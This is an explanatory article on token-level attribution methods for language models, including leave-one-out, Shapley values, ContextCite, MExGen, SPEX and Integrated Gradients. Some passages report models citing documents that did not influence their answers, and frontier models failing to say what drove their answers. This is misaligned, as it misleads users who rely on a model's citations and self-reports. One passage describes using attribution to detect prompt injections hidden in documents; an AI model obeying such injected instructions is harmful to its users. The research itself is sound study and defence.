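# Token-level attribution: measuring which input tokens drive a language model's output

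## What a token attribution score is

Token-level attribution methods measure how much each token (a word or word piece) in a language model's input influenced its output. They give each token a score, which software often displays as highlighting, with darker shades for larger scores. Engineers use the scores to find out why a model produced a particular wrong word. In systems that look up documents before answering, the scores also help identify which retrieved facts an answer used. *RIFT* (2026), a paper on a recent attribution method, gives this as one of the field's purposes.

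### From tokens to a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English words stay whole, while words in other languages are split more often. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a 12-word German title that becomes 27 tokens. The model stores a long list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary, and it first replaces each input token with its embedding. A stack of layers then revises the list at each position, mixing in information from earlier positions.

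After the last layer, the list at the final position has to become a prediction. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) sets out the step: the model multiplies the list by a matrix with one column per vocabulary token, which gives one raw score, or logit, for each possible next token. The vocabulary can be large, about 200,000 tokens for GPT-5. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If z(w) is the logit of token w, then

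p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Take a toy vocabulary of three French adjectives, "noir", "blanc" and "brun", with logits 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Now let the logit of "blanc" drop from 2 to 0. The logit of "noir" is still 4, but its probability rises to 0.936, because a rival has weakened. An input token can therefore matter to the probability of a word without touching that word's own logit.

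The model picks one token from this distribution, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the text starts with "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. If it picks "all", then "the" has a probability of 0.77 for the next position. The model generates the whole response this way, one token at a time. At every step, its input is the prompt plus the generated prefix, which is the part of the response already written.

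*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) starts from the rule that the probability of a response is the product of the token probabilities at each step. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.84, the response has a probability of 0.54. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers usually take the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum: −0.11 − 0.22 − 0.11 − 0.17 = −0.61. A fall of 0.7 in the logarithm means the probability has halved, and a fall of 2.3 means it has shrunk to a tenth.

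### The formal definition

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, define a token attribution method as a function

τ(p, X, S, Y) → one real number for each source in S.

Here p is the language model, X is the input sequence, Y is the sequence the model generated from X, and S is the list of sources, which are the parts of X that receive scores. A source can be as small as a single token, or it can be a sentence or paragraph. The sources can cover all of X or only part of it, such as a document pasted above a question.

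Taken literally, this definition would admit a function that returned random numbers, so it needs the added requirement that the scores reflect influence. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry tie influence to removal. If a source influenced the model to generate Y, removing that source from X should make Y less probable. They measure the change in the log-probability of Y. This log-probability is the usual default for the target, which is the feature of the output being explained, expressed as one number. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses other targets, scoring tokens for their influence on a single logit, on the whole predicted distribution or on the model's confidence.

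The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* uses the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?" as an example. The question splits into eight tokens, and the model's most likely next token is "No", with a log-probability of −1.02, or a probability of about 36 per cent. Attribution to "No" gives each input token a score. The score is positive if the token's presence raised the log-probability of "No" and negative if it lowered it, compared with whatever stands in for the token when it is absent. An answer of six tokens involves six predictions, which gives 8 × 6 = 48 scores, and the analyst has to decide which of them to look at or how to add them up.

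### Which token mattered?

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) illustrates this decision with the question of which token mattered when a model answers the prompt "Translate to French: The dog is black" with "Le chien est noir".

The figures in the table below are invented. Each entry shows how much the log-probability of one answer token falls when we remove part of the input. For each entry, the model rescores the original answer rather than writing a new one.

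| Text removed | Le | chien | est | noir | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "French" | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| "dog" | 0.4 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| "black" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| "Le chien est" (already written) | – | – | – | 4.6 | – |

Suppose we want to know why the model wrote "noir" at the fourth step, and we score every token in its input at that point. The largest score goes to the model's own words, "Le chien est". This is right, because without them the model would be at the start of its answer, where "Le" makes sense and "noir" does not. Someone checking the translation probably wants to know which word of the prompt "noir" came from. To find out, we keep the generated prefix in the input but score only the prompt tokens, and "black" then gets the highest score. The last column gives the scores for the whole answer, where "dog" has the highest score,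 5.0, and "black" has the lowest of the three prompt words.

Nguyen applies a real attribution method to this sentence and gets the same pattern for "noir". The scores concentrate on "Le chien est" when those words are eligible, and on "black" when they are not. Nguyen concludes that a score for a generative model has no fixed meaning until one specifies which question it is used to answer. That seems correct, and the row for "French" shows how easily a score can be misread. "French" gets only 0.1 for "noir" because "Le chien est" already shows the language. The low score doesn't make "French" irrelevant, since those words are in French only because the prompt specified French.

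In an intermediate case, *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) explains one phrase of a long response, using as the target the probability of that phrase given the prompt and the response up to that point.

### Influence is not support

In token attribution, a "source" is something that led the model to make a statement, whereas in everyday use it is something that supports the statement. Researchers had used "attribution" for the search for either kind of source. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) criticized this usage and proposed calling the search for support corroborative attribution and the search for causes contributive attribution, which includes token attribution.

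Input text can support a statement without contributing to the model's output, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a model misreads a fact in a document and writes something false. A search for support may well find nothing, because nothing in the document supports the false statement. *ContextCite* points out that a contributive method would lead to the misread fact, which is what someone correcting the error needs to see.

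Conversely, a document can support an answer without influencing it. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model can answer "Berlin" from what it learned in training, then cite a retrieved document that happens to say the same. The citation is correct, but a reader cannot tell from the output that the document played no part. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation and tested for it in Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer with citations. They took short phrases that the model had backed with a citation, typically two to four tokens long, pasted them into other documents without any supporting context, and ran the questions again. The model cited the altered document in 12 per cent of cases when it was a random document, 55 per cent when the model had previously cited it for something else, and 57 per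 cent when the model had identified it as relevant but had not cited it. The test shows that a few matching words are often enough to attract a citation from this model. It does not measure how many of the model's ordinary citations lacked influence, so it does not support the claim in the paper's summary that up to 57 per cent of citations are post-rationalised.

Low scores are also hard to interpret, because a passage can support an answer without influencing it. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* that a passage can state the fact an answer needs and still score near zero, because the fact is also in the model's weights and removing the passage changes nothing. They compared rankings of passages before and after further training that put some of the same knowledge into the weights. For LLaMA 3 8B, the before and after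 rankings from four attribution methods had an overlap of only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure of the methods, but one could equally say that the methods worked, since the passage no longer made a difference. The disagreement is over what the user needs. A lawyer checking a claim wants the supporting passage whether or not the model relied on it, and a removal score isn't suited to finding it.

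Language models are often poor at reporting what influenced their answers by default. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested eleven frontier models on questions that came with a suggested answer from the user. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it present and did so at most once in four attempts without it, and as non-influential if the model gave that answer at least three times in four without it. The models then had to state what their answers depended on. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their success rates on influential and non-influential suggestions, was between 0.50 and 0.66, where guessing gives 0.50. Nine of the eleven acknowledged an influential suggestion in at most 31 per cent of cases. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71 per cent, but it also credited 65 per cent of the suggestions that had made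 no difference. Training four smaller open models on the results of removal tests raised their balanced accuracy to between 0.85 and 0.90, so models can learn to report influence much better, though this still relies on removal tests to supply the right answers.

### Training data and internal components

Two other fields are also called attribution. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that these fields share most of their techniques with input attribution and differ in what they score.

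Training-data attribution looks for the training examples that shaped the model. It is easy to mistake for token attribution because it can highlight tokens too. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), for example, describes a method that scores the individual tokens of a training sample and picks out phrases such as "centered on the city of Rome". In the translation example, training-data attribution might turn up an old bilingual text about dogs, whereas token attribution can only choose among the words in the model's input.

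Component attribution scores parts of the model, such as a layer or a single attention head (a unit that moves information between positions). *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) uses it to locate the heads and layers that produce citations. The paper also holds that nobody can establish from inputs and outputs alone whether a model truly used a document, which conflicts with the removal test. Zhou and colleagues accept part of this. Their definition covers whether the answer depends on a piece of information, but it explicitly excludes internal reliance, since a model may process a passage thoroughly even if it would have given the same answer without it.

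### Where the idea came from

Token attribution adapts earlier work on image classifiers, with tokens in place of pixels. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered parts of a picture to see which of them mattered for the classification. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) ranked pixels by their influence on the score of a class and called the resulting picture a saliency map.

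Researchers measure a token's influence in three ways. They remove the token and see how the target changes, compute a gradient (the rate at which the target responds to a tiny change in the token's embedding), or trace information from the token through the model's attention and layers to the output. Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes divide the methods in much the same way. *RIFT* takes the third approach, treating the model as a network of paths and scoring each token by the path of least resistance between it and the answer.

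## Measuring influence by removing tokens

### Leave-one-out scores

The scores in the translation table came from removing part of the input, which researchers call ablation. Removing one token at a time gives leave-one-out scores. Let N be the full set of tokens we want to score, and let v(S) be the value of the target when the model sees only the tokens in the set S. Then

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i).

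As in the table, the model only rescores the original response, and a single run gives the log-probability of every token in that response. Scoring n prompt tokens takes n + 1 runs, one with the full prompt and one with each token removed, so a 1,000-token prompt takes 1,001 runs.

Two examples show what can go wrong. They use whole sentences, but the arithmetic is the same for tokens. In the first, a user asks for a museum's opening year, which a document gives in both its first and last sentences. The model needs only one of them to answer. In the second, the user asks where a film's director was born. One sentence names the director and another gives the director's birthplace, so the model needs both. The target is 1 if the model can answer and 0 if it cannot.

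| Sentences present | Target when the fact is stated twice | Target when both sentences are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

In the twice-stated case, removing either sentence leaves the target at 1, so each sentence scores 1 − 1 = 0. An engineer who trusted these scores would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the document, which it needed to answer. In the needed-together case, removing either sentence lowers the target from 1 to 0, so each scores 1. The scores add up to 2, although removing both sentences lowers the target by only 1.

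### Shapley values

Leave-one-out fails here because it tests each sentence only in the company of all the others. In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together, and the rule works for tokens too. Imagine adding the tokens to an empty prompt one at a time, in random order, and noting how much the target changes as each one arrives. A token's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

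φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain token i, and |S| is the number of tokens in S. The factorial fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the tokens of S come before i.

Two sentences can be added in two orders, and a sentence's Shapley value is the average of what it adds in each. In the twice-stated case, sentence A adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. In the needed-together case, A adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its value is again 0.5. Sentence B also gets 0.5 in both cases, by the same reasoning.

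Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions (or axioms):

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to v(N) minus the target's value with every token removed. Attribution researchers usually call this completeness.
- **Symmetry:** two tokens that always make the same difference get the same score.
- **Null player:** a token that never makes a difference gets 0.
- **Linearity:** the scores for the sum of two targets are the sums of the scores for each.

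Leave-one-out satisfies all of these except efficiency. Linearity is useful for language models because log-probabilities add up across a response, so an analyst can compute attribution scores for each output token separately and add them to get scores for the whole response.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the formula needs the target's value for every possible subset of tokens, and n tokens have 2ⁿ subsets. That means about a million model runs for 20 tokens and about 10³⁰ for 100, so in practice researchers estimate the values from a sample of subsets. *TokenShapley* (2025) instead combines Shapley values with a nearest-neighbour predictor, which guesses a token from similar stored examples. Shapley values for such predictors take little computation, but they apply to the language model only to the extent that the predictor behaves like it.

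### ContextCite: fitting a line to random removals

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, gets by with a few dozen runs. It fits a simple formula, called a surrogate, that predicts how the language model will react to any combination of removals, and then takes the scores from the formula. It works as follows:

1. Split the context into d sources, normally sentences, and keep the model's original response.
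2. Flip a coin for each source and delete the sources that come up tails.
3. Run the language model on what is left and record p, the probability it gives to the original response.
4. Convert p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). A probability cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, whereas a linear formula can produce any number.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, at least 32 times in the published tests.
6. Fit the formula b + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d to the recorded log-odds, where x_j is 1 if source j was present and 0 if it was absent. The weight w_j is the score of source j.

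The context often has more sentences than there are runs, so many different sets of weights would fit an ordinary regression equally well. ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes the total size of the weights and so sets most of them to exactly zero. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about January weather in Antarctica from an article of 98 sentences. With 32 ablations, two sentences received weights of 58.1 and 33.9, and the next highest weight was 3.06. The effect of removing both sentences was about the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, so a linear formula fitted well.

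In the twice-stated case the fit is only approximate, but the scores are still sensible. Under coin flips, the four combinations in the table are equally likely. The target averages 1 when sentence A is present and 0.5 when A is absent, because B is there half the time. The best-fitting weight for A is the difference, 0.5, and B's is the same (LASSO's penalty would shrink both slightly). The constant b is 0.25, so the surrogate predicts 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.25, where the true values are 0, 1, 1 and 1.

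The surrogate weights agree with Shapley values only up to two copies. If k sentences all contain the same fact, each has a Shapley value of 1/k, but its surrogate weight is 1/2^(k−1), because a copy matters only when the coin flips remove all the others. With five copies, the Shapley value is 0.2 and the weight is about 0.06. With ten, the figures are 0.1 and 0.002. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that their linear formula becomes inaccurate when many sources repeat the same information, and this calculation supports that suspicion. They suggest holding back a few ablations and checking whether the surrogate predicts their results.

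The number of runs can stay small because, in theory, it grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter and only with the logarithm of the total number of sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimated how many matter by removing one sentence at a time and counting those whose removal at least doubled or halved the probability of a statement. For 95 per cent of statements, the count was at most 11 in news summaries and at most 6 in question answering. But this is a leave-one-out test, so it would miss any fact that the context contains twice.

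ContextCite was tested on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. For each attribution method, the test removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the original statement fell. ContextCite with 32 ablations matched or beat scores from attention, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out, and using more ablations, up to 256, could improve it. Leave-one-out is by definition the best possible method when only one sentence is removed, so ContextCite can outperform it only when several are removed together.

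ContextCite also did better than Kernel SHAP, a widely used estimator of Shapley values that fits the same kind of linear formula but doesn't weight all ablations equally, as ContextCite does. With ten sources, Kernel SHAP gives an ablation that keeps one source 70 times the weight of an ablation that keeps five. ContextCite's advantage was largest when there were few ablations to learn from.

On DROP, a dataset of questions that require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph, word-level ContextCite matched or beat the other methods, but its scores predicted the effects of random removals less well than sentence-level scores did. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. A statement may depend on many words at once, and words may depend on one another more than sentences do. In one example, the model answered from a football report that the third quarter was scoreless. The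 word "scoreless" before "third quarter" got the highest score, 14.1, but the second-highest, 7.09, came from a phrase about a scoreless first quarter.

ContextCite can also help find prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document. The injected text was the top-scoring source in 90 per cent of handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini, 85 per cent of computer-optimised attacks on the same model, and about 99 per cent of a different type of computer-optimised attack on Llama-3-8B. The two Phi-3-mini tests had only 20 and 22 examples. In one of the misses, the attacker's string was meant to make the model refuse to summarise an article about a town in New York. The model did refuse, but the top score went to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. That score was right, because the model also refused when the attacker's string was removed.

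Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that attributing a response with 32 ablations takes 32 times as much compute as generating it. The ablations can run in parallel, and the same runs can be used to attribute every statement in the response. AT2, a later method, learns to use the model's attention to predict the effects of removing tokens.

### MExGen: text-only models and long documents

These methods need the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes MExGen, which can work from the model's output text alone. The model writes a new answer from the shortened input, and a function called a scalarizer turns the difference between the new answer and the original into a number.

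In their example, the question is where the singer Beyoncé was born. Given the full passage, the model answers that she was born and raised in Houston. Without the sentence about Houston, it replies that the answer is not in the context, and the scalarizer gives this reply 0.01. If only the words "and raised" are missing, it answers that she was born in Houston, which scores 0.4. The scalarizers include the similarity of the two answers' embeddings, a word-matching measure named BERTScore, and a classifier's estimate of whether the original answer implies the new one.

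The choice of scalarizer affects the ranking. For summaries by DistilBART, a small summarisation model, rankings based on BERTScore and on log-probability had a correlation of 0.58, where 1 means the same order. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probabilities when they are available, because those scores performed best when evaluated with the other measures.

For long inputs, MExGen searches from coarse to fine. It first scores whole sentences or paragraphs, then splits the few highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores again, leaving the rest whole. In a document of 40 sentences with 25 words each, leave-one-out on every word needs 1,000 removals. Scoring the sentences takes 40. Splitting the top three into words then leaves 75 words and 37 whole sentences to score, which brings the total to 152. The search doesn't look inside a sentence that scores zero in the first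 pass, so it can miss words that matter. If that pass uses leave-one-out, for example, a fact that appears in two sentences gives both a score of zero.

MExGen offers three ways to score the pieces at each level: leave-one-out; C-LIME, which fits a linear formula much as ContextCite does; and L-SHAP, which estimates Shapley values using only nearby text. C-LIME and L-SHAP remove only a few pieces at a time to keep the input close to the original, while ContextCite removes about half. This matters when two sentences state the same fact, because removing one leaves the other in place. A method that removes two of 50 sentences at random has a 1 in 1,225 chance of removing both, whereas deciding each removal by coin flip removes both a quarter of the time. Large removals are therefore better suited to finding repeated facts, and small ones to predicting the effect of small edits.

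The automated evaluation covered eight combinations of model and dataset. It removed the highest-scoring text, up to 20 per cent of the tokens, and measured how far the output moved from the original. All three MExGen variants beat PartitionSHAP, an existing tool that scores spans of tokens, on seven of the eight. On questions about Wikipedia paragraphs with Llama-3-8B, L-SHAP scored 57.0 and PartitionSHAP 38.5. PartitionSHAP scored higher on the eighth, by 33.2 to 32.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that it may find larger changes in some cases because it removes larger parts of the text. Plain leave-one-out did well for such a simple method, never scoring more than 2.5 points below the best MExGen variant. But all three variants test inputs close to the full text, so they may well miss the same facts when the text repeats them.

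MExGen also outperformed the models' own rankings of which parts of the input mattered most. Using log-probabilities, it scored about twice as high as the model's own ranking for IBM's Granite-3.3-8B. For the much larger DeepSeek-V3 on news summaries, MExGen had to work from text alone, and its best variant led by only 14.1 to 13.5.

In the human evaluation, 88 machine-learning practitioners at a technology company compared highlighted versions of news articles. 57 per cent said the BERTScore version better explained how the model had produced its summary, and 35 per cent chose the log-probability version. They also rated C-LIME above L-SHAP, although the two had performed about equally in the automated tests. Monteiro Paes and colleagues take the BERTScore result to mean that, in some cases, explanations may be no worse when only the model's text is available. The result is weak evidence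 for that, because participants saw only the article, the summary and the highlighting, and couldn't know what the model had relied on, so their answers show which highlighting people find convincing.

### Interactions between tokens

Shapley values and surrogate weights share a limitation. They give 0.5 to each sentence in both of the small cases, so they cannot show whether two sentences are substitutes or need each other. An interaction score can:

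I(A, B) = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither).

This score is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 in the twice-stated case and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 in the needed-together case. A negative score means that the two have overlapping effects, and a positive score means that their joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately treat both "never" and "fails" as positive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier rates the full sentence +2, −2 without "never", −1 without "fails", and 0 without either. The Shapley values are 1.5 for "never" and 0.5 for "fails", so "fails" appears mildly positive. The interaction score is 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 5, much larger than either Shapley value.

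The difficulty is finding the interactions that matter. Among 1,000 words there are about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. SPEX uses the fact that any target can be written as a sum with one coefficient for each group of tokens:

v(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T).

Here T runs over all groups of tokens, including the empty group, and F(T) is the group's coefficient. The sum adds F(T) if an even number of the group's members are present and subtracts it if the number is odd. In both of the small cases, each single sentence has a coefficient of −1/4. The pair's coefficient is −1/4 when the fact appears twice and +1/4 when the model needs both sentences, so this coefficient contains the information missing from the separate scores.

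SPEX assumes that nearly all the coefficients are close to zero and that the large ones belong to small groups of tokens. It uses an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals, to choose which tokens to mask. The changes in output from one mask to the next then show which tokens belong to each important group. On film reviews and two question-answering datasets, SPEX predicted the model's output under random masking up to 20 per cent better than methods that score inputs separately.

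Kang and colleagues also tried SPEX on a changed version of the trolley problem, a well-known ethical puzzle in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley away from five people. In their version, the trolley is already heading away from the people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini still gave the wrong answer 92.1 per cent of the time. Shapley scores attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a harmful interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". This fits the idea that the model was answering the familiar puzzle.

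For 100 inputs, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this to about a tenth. It uses the fact that important groups of inputs tend to contain smaller important groups. In samples from two tasks, dropping one member from an important group left another important group more than 80 per cent of the time. Decision trees, which split the data on one input at a time, are good at finding such patterns. ProxySPEX trains a collection of trees to imitate the language model's output on randomly masked inputs, then extracts the coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

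Across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the model's output about 15 to 25 per cent better than ContextCite's approach, LASSO on single inputs. With more runs, ProxySPEX kept improving after LASSO had stopped. One of the datasets was DROP with words as inputs, where interactions between words are a likely reason for ContextCite's weaker predictions. For n inputs, the tests used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n runs, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 inputs, compared with ContextCite's 32. That many runs is often hard to justify when the inputs are sentences, but it may be the only way to get a sensible answer for words such as "never".

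### What counts as removing a token

So far, v(S) has been the value of the target when the model can use only the tokens in S. There are several ways to remove the other tokens, and they can give different scores.

The simplest way to remove a token is to delete it, which shifts every later token forward. Deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give this example: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John. The measured effect then reflects both the loss of where Charlie lives and the new, false claim that John visits San Francisco.

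Masking attention leaves the token in place, so the other tokens keep their positions, but prevents those positions from attending to it. Substitution replaces the token with something else, such as a neutral filler, a special mask marker or another word. Some older models, including BERT, learned to handle a mask marker in training, but most models that generate text did not.

One objection to all of these methods is that the altered text is unlike anything the model was trained on. Deleting "black" from "Translate to French: The dog is black" leaves a sentence that breaks off after "is". If "noir" then becomes less probable, the score doesn't distinguish the effect of the missing colour from that of the broken sentence. Randomly deleting half the words, as word-level ContextCite does, leaves something close to gibberish.

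One way to avoid unnatural text is to remove whole sentences, since what remains is usually still readable, but this gives up token-level detail. Another is to replace the removed token with a plausible word. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried this with BERT and found no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string. This is mildly reassuring about crude removals, but it is a single informal finding. Checking a surrogate against held-back ablations does not solve the problem, because those texts are just as unnatural as the ones it learned from.

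Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, offer the most thorough reply. They compare the real token with every token that could have stood in its place, weighted by how well each fits the rest of the prompt:

A(i) = log [ p(R | P) / Σ q(t) p(R | P with t at position i) ].

R is the response, P is the prompt and the sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. The weight q(t) is the probability of finding t at that position given the words on both sides. A language model predicts only forwards, so q(t) is calculated using Bayes' rule. The probability of t given the earlier words is multiplied by the probability of the later words given t and the earlier words, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

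Suppose only three words can complete "The dog is …": "black" with weight 0.3, "white" with 0.3 and "brown" with 0.4. The response "Le chien est noir" has probability 0.5 after "black" and 0.01 after either of the others. The weighted average is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.157, so the score for "black" is log(0.5 / 0.157) = 1.16. Every sentence in the comparison is plausible under the model. A negative score means that the response would be more probable, on average, with another token in that position.

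Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a muddled reply to a prompt that began with the label "Passage", which its tokenizer splits into "Pass" and "age". The token "age" had a negative score, and the model ranked "entence", the end of "Sentence", above it. When Shilpika and colleagues replaced "age" with "entence", making the non-word "Passentence", the model gave a coherent answer.

The method takes a lot of computation, because each prompt token requires a run for every token in the vocabulary. The tests covered seven short prompts and eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The method was the best or close to it in most of the comparisons with five other methods, which were made on six of the models. Restricting the sum to the most probable replacements would reduce the computation, but Shilpika and colleagues have not yet tested this.

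The score also has a limitation that more computing power would not remove. The average always includes the real token, so the score cannot exceed −log q of that token. If the context makes "black" 90 per cent likely, its score is at most 0.11, however much the response depends on the colour. When a prompt contains a fact twice, each copy makes the other easy to guess, and both score close to zero, as they do under leave-one-out.

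Every way of removing a token compares it with something else, so none is neutral. Deleting "black" tests it against no word at all, replacing it with "white" tests it against one other colour, and averaging tests it against what the model would have predicted in its place. Replacing "black" with "white" is the right test for why the model wrote "noir" instead of "blanc", and it also leaves an ordinary English sentence.

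## Measuring influence by gradients

Removal tests require running the model many times on text with pieces missing. Computing a gradient takes one run on the original text and one calculation backwards through the model, from the output to the input. The gradient measures how sensitive the target is to very small changes in a token's embedding.

### From slopes to a score

Suppose raising one number in the embedding of the token "black" by 0.001 raises the log-probability of "noir" by 0.003. The slope for that number is 0.003 / 0.001 = 3. The gradient of this log-probability with respect to the embedding of "black" is the list of these slopes, one for each number in the embedding.

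For a prompt of 1,000 tokens with 2,000 numbers each, measuring the slopes by nudging each number in turn would take two million runs. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, finds all two million slopes in one backward pass. After the model runs forwards as usual, the software works back from the target, layer by layer, using the chain rule. If a number in the embedding affects an intermediate result with slope 2, and that result affects the target with slope 1.5, the slope along this route is 2 × 1.5 = 3. Adding the slopes along all routes gives the number's total slope. When the calculation reaches the input, it has produced a gradient for every token.

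A gradient with 2,000 entries is no use for highlighting, so researchers reduce it to one number. With g for the gradient and e for the token's embedding, the two usual reductions are

norm: ‖g‖ = √(Σ gⱼ²)

dot product: e · g = Σ eⱼgⱼ.

Liu and colleagues use the norm in Jacobian Scopes, and they prove that it measures the largest change in the target that a small nudge of fixed size can cause. The dot product, known as input × gradient, estimates how far the target would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming that the slopes stayed the same all the way. Here are three tokens with two-number embeddings and identical gradients:

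| Embedding | Gradient | Norm | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 2 |
| (−2, −1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | −2 |
| (4, −3) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0 |

The norm is never negative, so a word that made the output more likely looks the same as one that made it less likely. It also ignores which word is in the position, because it covers small changes in every direction, including directions that lead towards no real word. The dot product keeps the sign, but its positive and negative parts can cancel. The third token scores 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, although the target is as sensitive to it as to the other two.

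Neither reduction is clearly better in practice. Liu and colleagues tested both on six small language models and two datasets, replacing the highest-scoring tokens with zeros and measuring how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. For attributions of that token's logit, the gradient norm and input × gradient each did better in six of the twelve model-dataset combinations.

### Saturation

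Both reductions fail when the target has reached a ceiling. Take the function

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂),

where each x is a dial that runs from 0 (sentence absent) to 1 (sentence present). This is a smooth version of the earlier example in which two sentences state the same fact. Its slopes are

∂f/∂x₁ = 1 − x₂ and ∂f/∂x₂ = 1 − x₁.

At the full input (1, 1), both slopes are 0. The gradient norm and input × gradient are therefore also 0, although the output depends entirely on these two inputs.

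Leave-one-out gives the same two zeros, but gradients can also fail where leave-one-out works. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, even though setting x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

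The softmax function also saturates. The slope of log p(w) with respect to the token's own logit is 1 − p(w), which is 0.156 for a token with a probability of 0.844 and 0.001 for one with a probability of 0.999. The gradients of all the input tokens shrink together, so one can still rank the inputs for a single prediction. Comparing gradient sizes between predictions is riskier, since a very confident prediction can look as if nothing in the prompt influenced it. Using the logit as the target avoids this shrinkage but leaves out the rival tokens.

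### Integrated Gradients

The slope is zero at the full input, but it was not zero on the way there. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore add up the slopes along a path. They start from a baseline input x′, which stands for the absence of information, and move in a straight line to the real input x. At a fraction α of the way, the input is x′ + α(x − x′). By the chain rule, the target changes at the rate

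df/dα = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Adding up this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in the target, f(x) − f(x′). The right-hand side already has a separate term for each input, and that term, added up along the path, is the input's score:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα, with the slope taken at x′ + α(x − x′).

The scores therefore add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. For text, each xᵢ is one number in one token's embedding, and the token's score is the sum of the scores for all the numbers in its embedding.

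In the example, x₁ = x₂ = α along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the slope for x₁ is 1 − α. It falls steadily from 1 to 0, and its integral, the score for x₁, is 0.5. x₂ gets the same score, and the two add up to 1, which is f(1, 1) − f(0, 0). If k sentences contain the same fact, the slope is (1 − α)^(k−1) and each sentence gets 1/k, the same as its Shapley value. If the model needs two sentences together, f = x₁x₂ and the slope for x₁ is α. The score is again 0.5, so Integrated Gradients, like Shapley values, gives the same scores whether the model needs both sentences or just one of them.

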